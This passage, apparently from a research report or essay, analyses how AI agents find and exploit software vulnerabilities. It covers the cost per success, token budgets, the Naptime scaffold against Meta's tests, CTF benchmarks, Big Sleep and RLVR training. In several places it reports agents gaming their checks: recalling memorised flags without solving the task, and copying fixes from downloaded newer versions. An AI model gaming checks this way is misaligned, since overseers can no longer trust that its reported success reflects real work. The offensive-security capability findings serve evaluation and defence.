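But $20,000 isn't quite the *c*/*p* of that flaw either. Each agent started from a different file, and the team began with the files that Claude had ranked as most likely to contain bugs, so the runs did not share one fixed *p*. A run that started in the right part of the networking code surely had a better chance than one that started elsewhere. The same money also bought several dozen other findings, which puts the average cost of a finding in the hundreds of dollars. Even if the thousand runs had been true repeats, a single success would give a 95% confidence interval for *p* of about 1 in 40,000 to 1 in 180.

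Several hundred runs on the video library FFmpeg cost roughly $10,000 and found several important vulnerabilities. Carlini and colleagues had not yet seen a false positive there, which they credit to AddressSanitizer. They make the same point with an earlier search of Firefox by Claude Opus 4.6, the previous model. The team sent Mozilla 112 reports, and all proved to be real bugs.

In that search, Opus 4.6 reported a use-after-free in Firefox's JavaScript engine after twenty minutes, according to *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026). While the researchers were confirming and submitting it by hand, the model produced fifty more distinct inputs that crashed the program. Mozilla then encouraged them to send everything in bulk, without validating each crash first. By the end they had scanned nearly 6,000 files, or more than 50 for each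 report they sent.

All 112 reports described real bugs, but most were not vulnerabilities. Ben Asher and colleagues count 22 vulnerabilities, 14 of which Mozilla rated as high severity. Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026) also reports 22 security flaws among more than 100 bugs that Mozilla fixed. The automatic check confirmed that Firefox crashed, but Mozilla's engineers still had to judge which crashes mattered for security.

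The same team then asked Opus 4.6 to write exploits for the bugs it had found. An exploit counted only if it read and wrote a file on the target machine, which is again easy to check. The researchers had removed some of a modern browser's protections from the test environment. Several hundred attempts cost about $4,000 and yielded two working exploits, or about $2,000 each. So even with a reliable check, successes aren't cheap when *p* is low.

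### Longer attempts

An attempt can also be longer, which changes *p* itself. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, GPT-5.5 solved five of the institute's six longest tasks on every attempt. Without the limit, it solved the sixth on every attempt too.

AISI and Irregular, a security company, had studied larger budgets earlier in 2026 in AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. Each organisation ran part of its private set of cyber tasks, AISI with up to 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular with up to 1,000 turns. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so AISI used compaction, which condenses the earlier part of a run to help the model keep track of more of it. Irregular used a similar method.

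Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so each further gain took twice as many additional tokens as the one before. Models from November 2025 kept improving at large budgets, where older models gained less. An average attempt under the 50-million limit cost around $10, which a tester can easily afford once but may not want to pay many times for every task and model.

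McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at AISI, describe the institute's collection as 71 capture-the-flag tasks in fields such as web exploitation, cryptography and reverse engineering (working out how a program functions from its finished form). The agent attacks a small, self-contained target and has to retrieve a hidden text, the flag, which proves that the attack worked. The agent often has to find a weakness to do this, and the flag is as clear a check as a crash. But these tasks differ from searching for unknown flaws in real software, because whoever built the target knows that a solution exists, while a real program may have no flaw, or none that the agent can find.

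AISI's cyber ranges resemble bug hunting even less. They are simulated networks without active defenders, in which the agent starts with some access and must carry out a long sequence of steps. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two of AISI's ranges, a corporate network with 32 steps and an industrial control system with seven. Raising the budget from 10 to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. At a fixed budget of 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed on the corporate network rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Opus 4.6. In this test, eighteen months of new models therefore improved results much more than a tenfold increase in budget. On the industrial system, even the latest models averaged only 1.2 to 1.4 steps.

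McFadyen and colleagues reused the data from the 71 tasks, this time for ten models, and found that all ten were still improving when they reached 50 million tokens. Newer generations of models solved more of the tasks, especially the hard ones, succeeded on a larger share of their attempts, and used fewer tokens on the tasks they could solve. The researchers counted a task as solvable by a model only if at least two of five attempts succeeded, which excludes most lucky successes.

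*More compute, more capability* offers an explanation for the steady rise. Across AISI's tasks and a set of software-engineering tasks from METR, a research non-profit, the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve a task grew roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would need. Each increase in budget therefore lets agents solve some longer tasks. AISI also estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. For the best current models, this was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. Over the past year's models, the trend was about 60% steeper at the larger budget, so the budget also affects how fast the field seems to advance.

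Extra budget helps with some security tasks more than others. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) calculated how finished runs would have scored if a lower spending limit had cut them short. On Cybench, a set of offensive security tasks, success rose with both money and tokens because agents explored for longer and ran more commands. On BOTS v1, a defensive benchmark, runs that cost more did not reliably score higher. AISI suspects that the gains are greatest where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit. Ben Asher and colleagues have the same impression from their search for bugs in Firefox, where the agent got feedback from a trusted check during the run and could keep trying until it succeeded.

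### One long attempt or many short ones

A tester with 50 million tokens can spend them on one attempt or on 25 attempts of 2 million each. AISI and Irregular write that a model with 5% success at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million. At least one of the 25 short attempts would succeed on 72% of the tasks if every task has a 5% chance per attempt, but on only 5% if the model always solves the same few tasks. The tester therefore has to look at the results for each task to choose between short and long attempts.

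The best length for an attempt is the one with the lowest cost per success, *c*/*p*. AISI and Irregular measured this on their harder tasks and found that it first falls and then rises as the budget grows. Very short attempts almost never succeed, but as attempts become very long, more of the budget goes to runs in which the agent has already made a fatal mistake or is following a hopeless idea.

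McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten shorter ones at the same total budget, but only on five benchmarks outside security. Ten short attempts raised the average score from 41.7% to 60.6% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions answered without tools. On FrontierMath, where models write and run code to solve hard maths problems, they raised it only from 62.5% to 65.3%, and splitting the budget helped only once the total reached 9 or 10 million tokens. The scores for ten attempts are pass@10, so achieving them in practice would require a perfect check.

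Restarting may become attractive again at very large budgets. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) followed four agent systems from 100,000 to 100 million tokens and rated their solutions on the Elo scale, which is used to rank chess players. It compared their progress with the gains from independent sampling. If one set of independent tries is ten times as large as another, it contains the best solution overall ten times out of eleven, and those ten-to-one odds correspond to 400 Elo points. The agents improved throughout, but at the largest budgets all of them gained fewer than 400 points for each tenfold increase, so fresh tries would have brought more than further work on one solution. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* also found that longer runs reach a plateau, although it left out methods that compress the history, such as the compaction AISI used.

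### Why the use of a long budget may itself be trained

Anyone can allow longer attempts by changing a setting in the scaffold, but whether the extra tokens help depends largely on the model. Suppose a task takes 500 steps and any mistake ruins the run. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 0.7% of its runs, while one that does so 99.9% of the time finishes 61%. On a five-step task, the same models would finish 95% and 99.5% of their runs, a difference few people would notice. Training that makes each step slightly more reliable can therefore show up mainly as better use of long token budgets.

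Real agents can recover from mistakes, and this ability also depends on the weights. If the agent in the badge example had kept submitting longer and longer names to the registration form, a larger budget would only have led to more of the same failure. AISI and Irregular write that earlier models levelled off quickly because they had trouble keeping track of their situation, recovering from failures and planning far ahead. Compaction needs a similar skill when the model writes its own summaries, as in McFadyen and colleagues' main experiment, because a poor summary can leave out a clue the agent needs.

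An agent that can drop a bad idea partway through an attempt has less need to restart. This may explain why newer models gained less from splitting the budget across several attempts on all five of McFadyen and colleagues' benchmarks. On FrontierMath, three of the newest models did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one.

Some researchers want to train models to keep track of time. *Timely Machine* (2026) argues that this awareness should be part of the model itself, whereas some earlier work controlled an agent's budget with an external add-on. The paper notes that when an agent uses tools, the amount of text the model writes no longer determines how long a task takes, because a single command can run for a long time. A model that can judge how much time remains could decide for itself whether to continue a slow test or abandon it.

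No model that AISI tested finished the attack on its 32-step network with a budget below 30 million tokens, but a large budget alone was not enough. Sonnet 4.5 stopped improving early, and McFadyen and colleagues think it had reached the limit of its ability. A later version of Mythos Preview finished the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. Better weights can also let a model succeed with a smaller budget. On the six longest capture-the-flag tasks, Mythos Preview succeeded every time within 2.5 million tokens, including on the task for which GPT-5.5 had needed a higher limit.

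In these tests, newer models made better use of long budgets with the same type of scaffold. The tests did not observe training, so they cannot show whether developers achieved this by training on long tasks or through more general improvements. AISI and Irregular also caution that they cannot say precisely how much of the gain came from the model and how much from the scaffold.

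## What Project Naptime changed and what its scores measure

Google's Project Naptime allows a cleaner comparison because Glazunov and Brand ran the same models on the same tests with and without their scaffold. They reported scores up to twenty times those Meta had published two months earlier. That figure combines the effects of several changes, but their tables are detailed enough to separate them.

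### Meta's test

*CyberSecEval 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa et al., 2024) describes a set of security tests that Meta built for language models. In some of them, the model has to break a program of about 100 lines. A generator writes most of these programs at random, so a model can't have memorised them. For each random program, the generator also produces a working solution, hidden from the model, to guarantee that the test is solvable.

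Naptime used two kinds of test, both about memory errors in C or C++. The buffer overflow tests resemble the badge program. In one example, a program stores the number 11 behind two buffers and copies in the model's text without checking its length. An input that changes the number earns 0.5, and one that changes it to a value between 8,316 and 8,337 earns 1.0. The model must therefore work out how long the input must be and which bytes should come last. In the tests Google calls advanced memory corruption, the model only has to make the program crash, and there is no partial credit.

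Meta's prompt contained the whole source file and asked for a reply in JSON, a structured text format, with a single field for the answer. The model could not write down any reasoning, run the program or correct a mistake. Bhatt and colleagues at Meta used GPT-4 Turbo because GPT-4 didn't support JSON output. They asked each question several times and averaged the scores, which makes a result steadier but doesn't raise it the way pass@k does.

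GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.05 on the buffer overflow tests, and most models scored zero. Bhatt and colleagues concluded that language models had "a ways to go" and were unlikely to disrupt attack or defence in their present state. They expected improvement as models got better at coding in general. Glazunov and Brand liked the clear pass-or-fail check but said the way Meta posed the task made it unrealistically difficult.

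### How Naptime works

Glazunov and Brand drew five principles from their experience of finding vulnerabilities. A model should have space to reason in writing, an interactive environment in which it can correct near misses, and specialised tools like those a human researcher uses. A program should verify its results with certainty. The model should also explore different hypotheses in separate attempts. Glazunov and Brand had hoped it could pursue several within one attempt, but found this highly inefficient. They stress that this means a modest number of attempts, not an exhaustive search.

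The scaffold gives the model four tools. A code browser shows the source of any function and lists the places that refer to it. A Python tool runs short scripts, which the model uses for exact calculations and for building inputs that are awkward to type out. A debugger runs a sanitizer build of the target on an input and can pause it at a chosen line to show what is in memory. The model uses the fourth tool, a reporter, to give up or claim success. If it claims success, a separate part of the scaffold called the controller checks whether the program crashed. Each attempt can last up to 16 steps.

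Glazunov and Brand show one test with GPT-4's answers under both set-ups. The program reads a number, then a length, then text of that length. It copies the text into a buffer that may be too small. With Meta's prompt, GPT-4 answered with four Bs and a row of As. This looks like an attempt to overflow the buffer, but it ignores the input format, so the program would read the first four As as a length of more than a billion characters and reject the input.

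In Naptime, the model read the code function by function and correctly identified the unchecked copy before running anything. It then made nearly the same mistake as before, leaving out the first number, so the program again read four letters as a length. This time the model received the error message, worked out the cause and added the missing number, and the sanitizer stopped the program on the second try. The model had recognised the flaw from its training, and the feedback helped it with the format. Glazunov and Brand chose this example as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often feedback turned a failure into a success.

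### The buffer overflow scores

| Model | Meta's prompt, 1 attempt | Meta's prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |

All the scores in the table come from Google's own runs. The twentyfold improvement compares GPT-4 Turbo's score of 1.00, with Naptime and 20 attempts, to its 0.05 in Meta's paper, which did not allow repeated attempts. When the number of attempts is equal, Naptime raised the score from 0.02 to 0.71 for one attempt and from 0.20 to 1.00 for twenty. These are 35-fold and fivefold improvements, although the gains of 0.69 and 0.80 are fairly similar. Ratios are unreliable when the starting score is close to zero. If Glazunov and Brand had used their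 own 0.02 as the baseline instead of Meta's 0.05, they could have reported a fiftyfold improvement.

Repeating Meta's prompt twenty times also raised GPT-4 Turbo's score from 0.02 to 0.20, but only through partial solutions, which earned 0.5 each. It partly solved 40% of the tests and fully solved none. A partial solution only required an input whose length fell within a particular range of four bytes, which a model can hit by luck. The GPT models hit it more often because their answers varied more in length, while Gemini 1.5 Pro scored only 0.02 after twenty attempts. Glazunov and Brand expected scores from repeated prompting to level off around 0.50. The chance of a full solution on any attempt was apparently so low that more attempts helped little. With Naptime, GPT-4 Turbo fully solved every test within ten attempts.

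The wording of the task mattered too. Meta's prompt didn't mention that the model needed to exploit a memory error, and at first neither did Naptime's. Glazunov and Brand then added one sentence telling the model to find a vulnerability and use it to get a score of 1.0. With 20 attempts, Gemini 1.5 Flash's score rose from 0.26 to 0.72. Its weights and tools were the same, so its earlier score was low partly because the prompt hadn't made the task clear.

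### The memory corruption scores

On the other set of tests, Google's headline result was a rise from 0.24 to 0.76. The 0.24 was the earlier top score, and GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.16 in Meta's paper, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Google's Naptime Framework to Boost Vulnerability Research with AI* repeats Google's two figures in a passage about GPT-4 Turbo. Petrov and Volkov later attributed the rise to "straightforward agent modifications", although the check and the number of attempts had also changed.

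| Model | Meta's prompt, 1 attempt | With sanitizer, 1 attempt | With sanitizer, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.76 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.53 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.60 |

Adding AddressSanitizer doubled GPT-4 Turbo's score for a single attempt, from 0.16 to 0.32, without giving the model any extra help. The sanitizer caught memory errors that had previously gone undetected because they didn't crash the program, so the original test had probably missed about half of the correct answers. Allowing twenty attempts then raised the score to 0.42, and Naptime raised it to 0.76.

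In that order, the sanitizer accounts for 16 points of the rise, repeated attempts for 10 and Naptime for 34. If Naptime comes before the extra attempts, it accounts for only 4 points and the attempts for 40. Both calculations are valid. They differ because Naptime made each further attempt much more useful, so most of their combined gain came from using them together.

Gemini 1.5 Pro scored slightly lower with Naptime than without it on one attempt (0.26 against 0.28), but much higher with twenty attempts (0.60 against 0.35). Within a single attempt, the model has to request the right code, write valid Python, run the target and report the result, and it can fail at any step. Glazunov and Brand note that smaller models in particular struggled to do all of this reliably. They also left out Mistral's models because they could not get the multi-step set-up to work reliably with them.

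Some of the 0.76 came from a flaw in the tests. Many of the programs contained a function that accepted only digits and the letters *a* to *f* and deliberately halted the program on any other input. The function often processed the model's input directly, so a single invalid character could crash the program, which the check counted as a success. Glazunov and Brand removed this easy solution and repeated the tests. With 20 attempts, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.32 without Naptime and 0.55 with it, so Naptime's advantage shrank from 34 points to 23. Gemini 1.5 Pro's score hardly changed, at 0.58, and was now higher than GPT-4 Turbo's.

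Glazunov and Brand also tried larger budgets on the original tests. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 0.68 with 40 attempts of 16 steps and 0.76 with 20 attempts of 32 steps. Both budgets allow at most 640 steps, but longer attempts raised the score by 0.16, compared with 0.08 for additional attempts.

### What the same weights could do

Naptime left the weights unchanged, so GPT-4 Turbo was already able to solve all the buffer overflow tests when Meta scored it at 0.05. The model had to decide what to calculate, though some of this ability could be credited to the tools, since Python did the arithmetic. A real attacker or defender would have Python too. Meta wanted its tests to reveal breakthroughs that would matter for security policy, so the tests should measure what people could do with the model. Glazunov and Brand warn that a test without tools can miss a breakthrough.

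Meta's set-up also concealed differences between models. With 20 attempts at the buffer overflow tests, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.19 and GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.20. In Naptime, they scored 0.21 and 1.00. The training gain between the two models was therefore 0.01 with Meta's prompt and 0.79 with Naptime. The Naptime scaffold barely helped GPT-3.5 Turbo on these tests, so it did not make up for that model's weaker weights.

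The unclear prompt may have caused some of GPT-3.5 Turbo's trouble. Glazunov and Brand expected their extra sentence to help the model, as it had helped Gemini 1.5 Flash, but they report no score for GPT-3.5 Turbo with that sentence. On the memory corruption tests, it gained 18 points from Naptime with 20 attempts, or 7 after the easy solution was removed. So the scaffold helped it, but much less than it helped GPT-4 Turbo.

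The results are mixed for the search reading of the verifiability thesis. The check made success easy to recognise, but repeated guessing without feedback produced no full solutions on the buffer overflow tests. The large gains came when the model could also use the results of its failed tries within an attempt.

Glazunov and Brand thought that the tools still needed substantial progress before they could matter to a security researcher's daily work, a conclusion close to Meta's. Each test program contains a bug that the model can reach through direct input, whereas in real software much of the work is finding the right place to look.

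### Similar gains on capture-the-flag tests

Other researchers also obtained much higher scores on existing tests. InterCode-CTF has 100 high-school-level capture-the-flag tasks. *InterCode* (2023) argues that such tasks need trial and error, so its scaffold lets a model issue commands and read the results. GPT-4 solved 40 of the tasks in the original tests. A team at Google DeepMind later reported that Gemini 1.0 solved 24 of 81.

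In *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024) at the research group Palisade report solving 81 of 85 tasks, or 95%. Part of the difference between 40% and 95% comes from the choice of tasks. They excluded 15, most of which needed internet resources that were no longer available. When they ran GPT-4 with one attempt and the original style of scaffold, it again solved 40 tasks, but that was 47% of the remaining 85.

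GPT-4o's results give a fairer comparison. The original style of scaffold allowed ten commands, kept only the last five in view and cut each result to 500 characters. With it, GPT-4o solved 26 tasks with one attempt at each and 43 with ten attempts. In Palisade's final scaffold, GPT-4o on its own solved 79 with five attempts. The headline figure of 81 is slightly higher because a newer model, o1-preview, did the planning.

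The changes were simple. The model could see its full history, write down a thought before each command, make a plan and take up to 30 turns. The researchers also installed common tools and made the model reply in a fixed format. When they undid these changes one at a time, the agent solved three to eight fewer tasks, and removing the reply format caused the largest drop. Since no single change explains the rise, the changes must have overlapped or depended on each other. Replacing GPT-4o with the smaller GPT-4o-mini lowered the total by ten tasks, more than undoing any single change to the scaffold did.

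Papers differ on which tools matter. *Beyond Success Rate* cites EnIGMA, an agent with an interactive debugger and connection tools, as evidence that such tools help substantially. EnIGMA solved 72 of the 100 InterCode tasks. Turtayev and colleagues banned interactive tools and did better with ordinary commands, which suggests that at least these easy tasks didn't require them.

Memorized answers may have inflated Palisade's scores. Its agents sometimes submitted the flag from a different task. When the researchers told an agent to submit flags without solving anything, it got nine right, seven of them within two turns. The researchers believe some tasks were in the models' training text. Memorization can't easily explain GPT-4o's improvement, because the model had the same weights in both scaffolds, but longer attempts may have given it more chances to recall an answer.

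A scaffold can also hold a model back. Petrov and Volkov entered a ready-made coding agent, Claude Code, in two hacking competitions in March 2025. In the first, where agents could solve every task on their own machines, Claude Code solved 19 of 20. In the second, it solved 5 of 62, while the best AI entry solved 20. About two-thirds of the 62 tasks required contact with outside machines, which Palisade had not designed its set-up to handle. More work on a scaffold doesn't always raise the score. In the first competition, one team spent about 500 hours building its agent and another spent 17, and both solved 19 tasks. The tasks may have been too easy to show a difference between the two agents.

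### From Naptime to Big Sleep

Naptime's main purpose was variant analysis, the search for flaws similar to one that developers have already fixed. Later in 2024 it became Big Sleep, a joint project of Google's Project Zero and Google DeepMind. That autumn, Google Project Zero (2024) announced the agent's first discovery in real software, a memory error in the widely used database engine SQLite. The developers fixed the error the day it was reported, before it appeared in an official release.

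The team collected recent changes to SQLite, discarded the trivial ones, and asked the agent to look for related problems remaining in the code. Each change gave the agent a place to start looking, which addressed part of the difficulty that Glazunov and Brand had described. In the successful run, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote a test that failed because it needed a component missing from that build of SQLite. The model then switched to a built-in component, and the program crashed because of a slightly different bug from the one the model had been looking for. After the crash, the model explained the cause much more accurately than before.

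The crash came from an assertion, a statement that halts a test version of a program when a condition does not hold. The easy solution in Meta's tests had also relied on an assertion, but the one in SQLite protected against a real danger. Release versions of SQLite omit the assertion, and in those versions the same input made the program write outside its buffer.

Google also tried to find the bug by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs, but the fuzzer had not found it after 150 hours of processor time. This is weak evidence that the agent was better, because the fuzzer is poorly suited to database queries. The existing fuzzing set-ups had also missed the bug for mundane reasons, such as leaving out the affected component. The team thought a fuzzer designed for the target would probably be at least as effective as Big Sleep. The announcement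 describes one success but doesn't give the number of runs, so readers can't calculate a success rate from it.

In July 2025, *A summer of security* (Walker, 2025) reported that Big Sleep had found another flaw in SQLite, one that only attackers had known about. Google's threat analysts supplied information that guided the search. According to Techzine, the analysts had seen signs that attackers were preparing to use a flaw but could not identify it. So in both cases people narrowed the search before the agent began.

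### After the 2024 scores

Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) describes a new scaffold, built in early 2026, that uses Gemini to search the Chrome browser's code for vulnerabilities. Its discoveries include a 13-year-old flaw that could have let an attacker who already controlled part of the browser read files on the computer. Google later gave the scaffold Chrome's entire code history and a record of its past vulnerabilities, added a separate agent to criticise findings, and began searching the same code repeatedly. Unlike Naptime, which ran its targets in a debugger, the scaffold analyses source code "strictly at rest", and a later stage tests whether reported bugs can be reproduced.

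Chrome 149 and 150 fixed 1,072 security bugs, more than the previous 23 versions combined. SecurityWeek attributes this to the new scaffold, but Google also describes a surge in reports from outside researchers and says AI now drafts fixes for most vulnerabilities, so the scaffold's discoveries don't fully explain the total. Gemini has also changed since 2024. The Chrome figures matter much more for security than Naptime's scores, but it is much harder to tell from them what caused the improvement.

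Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, uses a chain of agents that map a codebase, then propose possible flaws and judge each other's proposals. Help Net Security's *Google’s AI security agents found 100+ critical software vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that the agents found more than 100 serious flaws in two days during one investigation. Mandiant's consultants reproduce every finding before they accept it. Mandiant writes its own vulnerable programs to measure the system, as a precaution against memorised answers.

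Google's threat researchers compared flaws that AI probably discovered with other flaws disclosed since January 2025. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports that half of the AI discoveries let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26% of the rest. The researchers think this largely reflects the targets people choose for the agents. Even so, these are serious flaws in real products, which are much larger than 100-line programs.

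The tests have also changed. Meta released a successor, *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), within months, and researchers now mostly use real software. The version of CyberGym that *Feyospace-v1* (2026) uses has 1,507 tasks. According to *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026), an input counts only if it crashes the vulnerable version of a program but not the repaired one. This rule would have excluded the easy solution in Meta's tests, because a wrong character would have crashed both versions. *SEC-bench Pro* (2026) has 344 tasks from two browser engines and the Linux kernel, and accepts only the intended crash, triggered with no more access than the task allows.

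Tools and written reasoning are now standard in such tests. *SEC-bench Pro* runs its models in ready-made coding agents, and *Feyospace-v1* sets no fixed limit on the number of turns, whereas Naptime allowed 16 steps. A new scaffold is therefore unlikely to produce another twentyfold improvement simply by letting a model reason and run code. Smaller differences in set-up still matter, so government testers from the UK, the EU and Australia ran two models on InterCode and another hacking benchmark to find out which settings affect the results (*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, 2026). Unequal comparisons also persist, as on CyberGym, where *Feyospace-v1* compares open models that it ran in one common scaffold with closed models whose developers reported their own scores.

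## How automatic checks become trained ability

In the Naptime and InterCode experiments, the model's weights never changed, so anything an agent worked out during an attempt was lost when the attempt ended. A developer can instead save the attempts and the check's results and train the model on them. The usual method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the reward comes from an automatic check.

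### Learning from a group of attempts

A common version of RLVR, Group Relative Policy Optimization, repeats four steps:

1. The model makes a group of attempts at the same task, each from a fresh start.
2. An automatic check scores every attempt, usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.
3. The training program subtracts the group's average from each score.
4. It adjusts the weights so that the text of above-average attempts becomes more probable and the text of below-average attempts less probable, in proportion to the difference.

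Suppose an agent makes 16 attempts at the badge program and four of them crash it through the bulk import. The average score is 0.25, so each success counts +0.75 and each failure −0.25. If only one attempt succeeds, it counts +0.94 and each failure −0.06. Many versions also divide by the spread of the scores, which gives a rare success even more weight.

The check scores the run as a whole. If a successful run opened the printer settings before it found the bulk import, training makes that detour more likely too. Over thousands of tasks, such detours occur about as often in failures as in successes, so their effects roughly cancel out, while the steps that help occur more often in successes. The method therefore needs many attempts.

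*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines the goal of RLVR as maximizing expected reward. With a pass-or-fail check, the expected reward on a task is *p*, the chance that a single attempt succeeds. RLVR therefore aims to raise the average *p* over the training tasks, which is the same as raising pass@1, and gives no separate credit for pass@k.

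If all 16 attempts fail or all 16 pass, each score equals the average, so every difference is 0 and the weights don't change. The model learns only from groups with mixed results, which occur with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁶ − *p*¹⁶, where *p* is the chance that a single attempt passes.

| Chance per attempt, *p* | All 16 fail | All 16 pass | Mixed results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
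| 0.001 | 98.4% | about 0% | 1.6% |
| 0.01 | 85.1% | about 0% | 14.9% |
| 0.1 | 18.5% | about 0% | 81.5% |
| 0.5 | about 0% | about 0% | almost 100% |
| 0.9 | about 0% | 18.5% | 81.5% |
| 0.99 | about 0% | 85.1% | 14.9% |

At *p* = 0.001, a developer needs about 63 groups, or roughly 1,000 attempts, to get one group that contains a success. A user who wanted only to solve the task would also need about 1,000 attempts on average. A task that is easy to check can therefore still be hard to train on, because the model must already succeed sometimes, just as it must for a search at run time.

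The Chinese company Xiaomi describes a large training run of this kind in *MiMo-V2.6* (2026). Each step used 1,568 tasks with 16 attempts at each, or about 25,000 attempts, and the system filtered out groups in which every attempt passed or every attempt failed. The reinforcement learning cost $2.6 million for the larger of two models. Producing and scoring the attempts accounted for 56.5% of that cost (43.8% for producing and 12.7% for scoring), and updating the weights accounted for the other 43.5%.

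### Getting the first successes

Developers can avoid groups of attempts that all fail by choosing easier tasks, allowing longer attempts or rewarding partial progress. *Mastermind* (2026) trains a planning model to reproduce known vulnerabilities and gives it feedback on intermediate milestones. An attempt that makes some progress can then score higher than one that makes none, even if neither causes a crash.

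A simpler way to train on checked attempts is to fine-tune a model on the successful ones. A model tries many tasks, a program keeps the runs that pass, and the developer trains a model to predict the text of those runs, much as it learned to predict ordinary text. The developer discards the failed runs instead of using them to make mistakes less likely. The successful runs can come from a different model, so the model being trained doesn't need to have solved any of the tasks itself.

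Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, used this method on 658 capture-the-flag challenges. Two existing models, DeepSeek-V3-0324 and Qwen3-Coder, supplied the successful runs. The researchers added people's published solutions to the prompts as hints, with the flags removed. In a test of six models, the hints raised the average number of challenges solved from 168 to 217. The researchers also varied details such as file paths and port numbers between attempts, which raised Qwen3-Coder's total from 169 to 211 with four attempts per challenge.

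They then deleted the hints from the recorded runs and kept at most two runs per challenge, which left 486 runs covering 274 challenges. The models they trained on these runs had to work without hints. Hints and repeated attempts help only at run time, but here training on the resulting successful runs changed another model's weights. An improvement that begins as better elicitation can therefore become a training gain in a later model.

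The check determines what the model learns, including any shortcut that passes. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) criticizes CTF-Dojo for verifying a run by the captured flag without examining how the agent got it. An agent that recalled a flag from memory, as Palisade's agents sometimes did, would pass, and training would reward the recall. Zhuo and colleagues prevent this in some cases by generating a new flag for each run where the challenge allows it.

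Xiaomi found similar shortcuts in ordinary programming tasks. When asked to repair an old version of a program, its agents sometimes downloaded a newer version and copied the repair. Xiaomi cut off network access, removed leftover files that could reveal a solution, and had a separate agent look for further loopholes until it could find no more.

### New ability or greater reliability

Researchers disagree about whether RLVR gives a model new abilities or only makes it better at using those it already has. Yue and colleagues tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. They reasoned that if training adds abilities, a trained model should solve problems that the original cannot solve even with hundreds of attempts.

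One study compared models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On one set of mathematics problems, an original model with 32 billion weights led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. In another experiment, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during training, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

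Training can raise a model's score with one attempt per problem but lower its score with many. Suppose a model solves each of ten problems 2% of the time. After training, it solves five of them 80% of the time and never solves the other five. With one attempt at each problem, its expected score rises from 2% to 40%. With 256 attempts at each, the original model would solve about 99% of the problems and the trained model 50%.

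Lucky guesses could have inflated the original models' scores in mathematics, where a wrong argument sometimes ends in the right number. To check this, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems the models had solved in a set of school mathematics questions. The original model had at least one valid argument for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The curves crossed in the same way for programs, where a lucky guess is unlikely to pass every test.

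Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already produce. All six RLVR algorithms they tested left much of that existing ability unused, with the trained models' pass@1 more than 40 points below the original model's pass@256. By contrast, a model trained on a stronger model's written solutions did better than its original at every number of attempts, so Yue and colleagues think this method can add new reasoning patterns. CTF-Dojo uses the same method when it trains a smaller model on runs by DeepSeek and Qwen3-Coder.

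*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) challenges the conclusion about RLVR. It examined problems that a model had failed in all 256 attempts. During training, the model began to solve some of them, including some from a benchmark outside the training set. The paper attributes the fall in overall pass@256 to too much training on problems the model already solved fairly often. When only the hardest problems contributed to weight updates, pass@256 rose above that of the original model.

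However, a model with a success rate of *p* = 0.001 per attempt also fails 256 times in a row 77% of the time, so the original model might have solved some of these problems in a few thousand attempts. The two sides then disagree mainly about what counts as a new ability, because an improvement from one success in 10,000 attempts to one in ten can be described as either a new ability or a more reliable existing one.

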